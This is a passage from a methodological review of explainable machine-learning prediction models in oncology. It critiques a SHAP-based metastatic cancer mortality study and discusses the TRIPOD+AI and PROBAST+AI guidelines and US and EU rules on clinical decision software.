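The main outcome should be the accuracy of clinicians' decisions, with separate figures for right and wrong predictions. An explanation that helps clinicians catch errors can still make their decisions less accurate overall. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 patients. Without an explanation, clinicians follow 90% of its right advice and reject 30% of its wrong advice, which gives 81 + 3 = 84 correct decisions. If the explanation makes them more sceptical, so that they follow 80% of the right advice and reject 50% of the wrong advice, they make 72 + 5 = 77 correct decisions. The explanation could be worthwhile if the errors they catch are much more dangerous than the ones they add, but the researchers should decide how to weigh the two before they see the results.

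The test also needs enough clinicians to detect a difference between groups. If each clinician saw one wrong prediction, the researchers would need about 93 clinicians in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share who reject it. Showing each clinician several wrong predictions would reduce that number, but less than proportionally, because someone who trusts the model in one case will probably trust it in the next.

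## Reviewing a published model and its explanation

A reviewer of a published model often has only the paper, so she can't shuffle inputs or plant faults. She can still find out what the model predicts and for which patients, and whether its explanation has a clear meaning.

Nalela, Rao and Rao (2026) used a common design in *Explainable AI for Predicting Mortality Risk in Metastatic Cancer*. They trained several models, ranked the inputs with SHAP and used the top inputs in survival analyses. The paper is open access and the data are public. "Not reported" below means not reported in the main text. The supplement or shared code may contain some of the missing details.

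### The study and its results

The data cover 25,775 patients with 27 types of cancer at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. They come from Nguyen's *Genomic characterization of metastatic patterns from prospective clinical sequencing of 25,000 patients*, which studied how genetic changes relate to where tumours spread. The inputs include the number of metastatic sites, the organs affected, the tumour mutational burden (how many mutations the tumour has) and the fraction of the tumour's genome that is altered.

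Nalela and colleagues balanced the data so that 10,169 patients were alive and 10,169 had died, then kept 20% (4,068) for testing. XGBoost had the best AUC, at 0.82, compared with 0.80 for a random forest and 0.79 for logistic regression. Separate models for the five most common cancers had AUCs from 0.68 (pancreatic) to 0.88 (prostate). SHAP ranked the number of metastatic sites first, followed by mutational burden, fraction of genome altered, and metastases in the liver and bone. In the survival analyses, an XGBoost version of the Cox model had a C-index of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for an ordinary Cox model.

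The researchers were right to compare XGBoost with simpler models, choose its settings without using the test patients, and report calibration and confidence intervals. They also warn in their discussion that a high AUC doesn't make a model useful.

The paper wrongly reports that XGBoost "correctly stratified" 3,335 of the 4,068 test patients, or 82%. The 0.82 is the AUC, which is the share of patient pairs that the model ordered correctly. The model classified 3,010 patients correctly, or 74%.

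### What outcome did the model predict?

The classifiers predicted whether a patient was alive or dead at last follow-up, with no time limit. Suppose 2% of the remaining patients die each month. About 22% of those followed for one year will have died, compared with 62% of those followed for four years, even though both groups have the same prognosis. A classifier could therefore gain accuracy by identifying patients with long follow-up. Its output is not the chance of surviving one year, five years or any other fixed period.

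*TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) lists the time horizon and how the analysis handled censoring among the things prediction studies should report. The XGBoost-Cox model accounts for censoring, so its C-index of 0.70 is better evidence about survival than the classifier's AUC.

Some of the survival figures may still ignore censoring. Nalela and colleagues give a median survival of 21.6 months for prostate cancer and an upper quartile of 38.2 months, although only 26% of those patients had died. The upper quartile is below 44 months for each of the five most common cancers, which would mean that three-quarters of those patients had died by then. Such high mortality is hard to reconcile with their estimate that 30% of all patients with metastases were alive at 80 months. The quartiles probably describe how long the hospital followed patients, whether or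 not they died.

A fixed time horizon can introduce its own bias. *Stage-Specific Cancer Survival Prediction Enriched by Explainable Machine Learning* (Poorhasani and Iancu, 2026) predicted five-year survival in American registry data. It counted patients as survivors if they had at least 60 months of follow-up and were still alive, and as non-survivors if they died of their cancer before 60 months. It excluded everyone else, including people who lived for more than five years and then died.

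In an invented group of 100 patients, 30 die of cancer within five years, 30 are still alive after more than five years, 10 live past five years and then die, and 30 are alive when their follow-up ends before five years. The rule keeps 60 patients, half of whom died within five years. Among the 70 whose five-year outcome is known, 43% died within five years, and even that figure is too high, because the 30 with short follow-up were all alive when last seen.

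A reviewer should also ask when follow-up started and when the hospital recorded each input. Nalela and colleagues set out to measure survival from diagnosis, but patients had to live long enough to have their tumours sequenced, which introduces immortal time. They also do not report when the hospital recorded the metastases. If it kept adding metastatic sites until the last visit, the top-ranked input would include spread that no doctor could have known about at the time of the prediction.

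### Did balancing come before the split?

The researchers balanced the classes before dividing the patients into training and test sets. This order is most dangerous when balancing adds copies of patients, because the same person can end up in both sets. Removing patients doesn't cause that problem. The paper says the researchers "down-sampled the minority class", but this would have made the imbalance worse, so they presumably removed living patients.

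If the researchers kept everyone who died, then 39% of the original patients had died and the researchers removed about a third of the survivors. The AUC would hardly change, but the predicted probabilities of death would be too high for the hospital's real patients. A predicted risk of 50% would correspond to about 39%, and a predicted 70% to about 60%. The calibration plot would not show this, because the test patients have the same artificial mix of deaths and survivors. The TRIPOD+AI checklist includes a warning about this effect and a request for researchers to describe any recalibration. Nalela and colleagues report none, though they recommend checking calibration again before clinical use.

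The balancing also affects two figures offered as a guide for doctors. In the abstract, the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive predictions that are right, is about 70%. The negative predictive value (NPV), the share of negative predictions that are right, is about 80%. According to the discussion, the 70% means that seven in ten patients whom the model classifies as high-risk die. But the methods section defines being alive as the positive class, so the 70% would refer to predictions of survival.

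| Source of the figures | Predicted deaths that are right | Predicted survivals that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, as the discussion interprets it | 70% | 80% |
| Abstract, if "alive" is the positive class | 80% | 70% |
| Results section at a threshold of 0.50, if "alive" is the positive class | 74% | 77% |
| The same threshold with 39% of patients dead | 65% | 83% |

The last row is calculated from the reported sensitivity and specificity. The abstract's figures are for the threshold that best balances sensitivity and specificity. That threshold is 0.50 according to the results section, so the first three rows should agree.

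Poorhasani and Iancu left every class at its natural size and gave the rarer one more weight in training. Weighting can distort probabilities too. One setting they tested gave survivors five times the weight, which can turn a true survival chance of 10% into a prediction of about 36%. They chose among the settings by AUC, which doesn't measure whether predicted probabilities are accurate.

### What do the SHAP values measure?

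The methods section states that survival is the positive class in the SHAP analysis, so a positive value should mean a better outlook. But the figure captions describe effects on "predicted mortality risk", and one says that having more metastatic sites moves patients to the right, towards higher risk. The two descriptions conflict unless the researchers reversed the values before plotting them.

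A reader can guess what the chart means for metastatic sites, because having more of them is obviously worse. But that guess relies on medical knowledge, so the chart can't then count as confirming that knowledge. Guessing is much less safe for mutational burden. A high burden can make a tumour more likely to respond to immunotherapy, which is why the LORIS score uses it.

Nalela and colleagues do not report the scale of the SHAP values (usually log odds for XGBoost), the reference group, or how the program filled in hidden inputs. The ranking still gives a rough idea of which inputs moved the predictions most, but without these details readers cannot convert a patient's bar into percentage points or tell which patients she is being compared with.

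### Do the inputs overlap?

Some of the model's inputs almost certainly overlap. One input is the number of metastatic sites, and others record whether the cancer has reached the liver, bone, lung and other organs. Someone with metastases in the liver and bone presumably has a count of at least two. The researchers report no check for overlap. Poorhasani and Iancu found generally weak correlations between their numeric inputs, but they did not check stage codes or other categorical inputs.

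The Cox model shows why overlap matters here. These are some of its hazard ratios:

| Input | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Any metastatic disease | 2.18 (1.97–2.42) |
| Each additional metastatic site | 1.03 (1.02–1.04) |
| Liver metastasis | 1.81 (1.73–1.90) |
| Bone metastasis | 1.43 (1.37–1.50) |
| Fraction of genome altered | 1.32 (1.19–1.46) |
| Tumour mutational burden | 1.00 (0.99–1.00) |

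A patient with liver and bone metastases has 2.18 × 1.81 × 1.43 × 1.03², or about 6 times, the hazard of a similar patient with no metastases. Without the last factor, which comes from the site count, it would be 5.6 times. SHAP ranked the count first, but the Cox model gives it very little weight once the individual organs are included. Both models may be using the same information about spread and dividing it differently among the inputs. The researchers could test how much XGBoost relies on that information by shuffling the count and all the organ variables together.

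Nalela and colleagues conclude that SHAP and the Cox models "consistently identified" the same prognostic factors, including mutational burden. They also say that a higher burden raises the risk of death, but the hazard ratio doesn't support this. Its confidence interval runs from 0.99 to 1.00 and its P value is below 0.001, so the unrounded ratio is probably just under 1. If it were 0.996, a burden 20 units higher would go with a hazard about 8% lower.

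### Which patients did the survival analyses use?

The researchers used SHAP to select inputs and then tested those inputs on "all of the original data", including the patients they had used to train XGBoost. When the same patients select the inputs and test them, the P values are too small. If none of 39 independent inputs were related to survival, the chance of finding at least one with P < 0.05 would still be 86%.

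This matters little for liver metastases, where the effect is large and oncologists already knew about it. It matters more when Nalela and colleagues present the agreement between SHAP and the survival analyses as evidence that the model learned "underlying disease biology" and not an accident of the data, because any peculiarity of these patients would appear in both analyses. The main text also doesn't report whether the C-indices of 0.70 and 0.66 come from patients not used in training. If they don't, XGBoost's lead over the Cox model could be partly due to overfitting.

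It is unclear which patients the analyses included. The researchers report 80-month survival as 3,041 of 10,169 patients with metastases and 8,135 of 10,169 without. But 10,169 is the size of each of the living and deceased groups in the balanced data. About 85% of patients with the five most common cancers had metastases, so the groups with and without metastases are very unlikely to be the same size. The counts look like survival percentages multiplied by the wrong total.

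### Has anyone tested it at another hospital?

The researchers acknowledge that the study includes no other hospital and that less than 15% of the patients were from non-White groups. They also note that the hospital preferentially sequenced advanced cancers, which may have inflated the importance of mutational burden. The test set therefore shows how well the model ranks similar patients at the same cancer center.

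When the data come from only one hospital, whole hospitals can't be held out, but a reviewer can still ask for a simple baseline, such as a model given only the cancer type. The share of patients who had died ranged from 26% in prostate cancer to 60% in pancreatic cancer. Among the five most common cancers, this baseline would have an AUC of 0.61. The global XGBoost model did not have cancer type as an input, but its inputs included where the cancer had spread, which partly indicates the type. The separate breast and prostate models have AUCs of 0.85 and 0.88, so differences between cancers can't explain most of the accuracy.

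Differences in stage could explain more of it. Despite the paper's title, about 15% of patients with the five most common cancers had no metastases, and separating them from the rest can raise a model's AUC. Poorhasani and Iancu trained a separate model for each stage partly for this reason. Nalela and colleagues could report the AUC for only the patients with metastases.

### What do the researchers conclude from the ranking?

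The researchers conclude that the model's decisions are "demonstrably driven by biologically plausible features" and that this plausibility is fundamental to clinicians' trust. The features are plausible, but they would be just as plausible if the outcome had no time horizon, the probabilities were too high and the site count included metastases found after the prediction. The researchers don't report changing any inputs and rerunning the model, so they haven't demonstrated what drives its decisions.

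The study also proposes showing each risk score with its SHAP explanation in hospital records, as an "explain-and-act" tool. A low-risk result could justify longer gaps between follow-up visits, and a high-risk result would prompt doctors to discuss more intensive treatment. The study provides no evidence that patients would benefit from either change. It supports the narrower conclusion that, at this hospital, the number and location of metastases help distinguish patients who had died by last follow-up from those who had not, and that XGBoost distinguishes them slightly better than logistic regression.

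### What the guidelines ask about explanations

TRIPOD+AI covers many of these gaps. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 main items, divided into 52 subitems, including the time horizon, the timing of inputs, class balancing and the division of the data. None concerns explanation methods. Researchers could follow the whole checklist without stating which output SHAP explained, which reference group they used or whether anyone had tested the explanation. The most helpful item covers providing the full model, as a formula, code or software, because other researchers could then calculate and test explanations themselves. Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist covers reporting and does not measure a study's quality.

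PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is a tool for judging the quality and risk of bias of prediction models. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* describes its 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The questions fall into four domains: participants and data, predictors, outcome, and analysis. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, the assessment covers whether inputs are available when doctors would use the model and whether information leaked from the test data. None of the domains covers explanations, so a model could have a low risk of bias even if its SHAP chart misrepresents it.

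Validating a model does not validate its SHAP or LIME explanations, because those values are estimated separately from the model's prediction. In the Dutch breast cancer study, LIME's values for some inputs often changed sign between runs on the same model. In the published peer-review file for their oncology review, Ladbury and colleagues were asked whether explanations need validating. They replied that "as long as the model has been validated, so too are the explanations", just as nobody validates each coefficient of a Cox model. But a Cox model uses its coefficients to calculate the prediction, so they are not separate estimates as SHAP and LIME values are.

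Few studies have counted how often oncology papers report these details. Reviewers have begun to use PROBAST+AI in cancer, for example in a review of liver cancer models, *AI-Driven Predictive Models of Early Recurrence of HCC After Surgical Resection*. Outside oncology, *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older version of the tool because many studies did not report calibration, thresholds or safeguards against leakage. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2026) introduces a scoring system that should make such counts easier, but the system follows the checklist, so it will probably not count missing reference groups. The closest figure for explanations is from Fotopoulos's review of cancer imaging, in which about half the studies reported some validation of the explanation.

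### What American and European rules require

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. Another is that the software doesn't analyse medical images, so a model that reads slides or scans can't qualify, however good its explanation. In its guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends giving clinicians a plain-language account of the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of validation.

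A SHAP chart alone would probably not meet the condition about independent review, although this is an interpretation, not an FDA ruling. A clinician can't repeat the calculation from the chart, and the chart contains no information about the training patients or the model's accuracy. A published formula with validation results comes much closer to meeting the condition. Nalela and colleagues do not rely on the exemption and instead suggest submitting their model as a Class II device, which the FDA regulates as moderate-risk.

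The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. Developers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and provide instructions that cover accuracy and limitations. They must also enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, guard against automation bias and override it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems.

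The Act does not prescribe SHAP or any other method. A SHAP chart could help users interpret an output, but it probably wouldn't satisfy either duty on its own, because it doesn't show how accurate the model is or which patients it suits. Courts or regulators may interpret the duties differently. A chart like the one in the Memorial Sloan Kettering study would be especially hard to defend, because a doctor can't interpret a bar without knowing whether it points towards survival or death.
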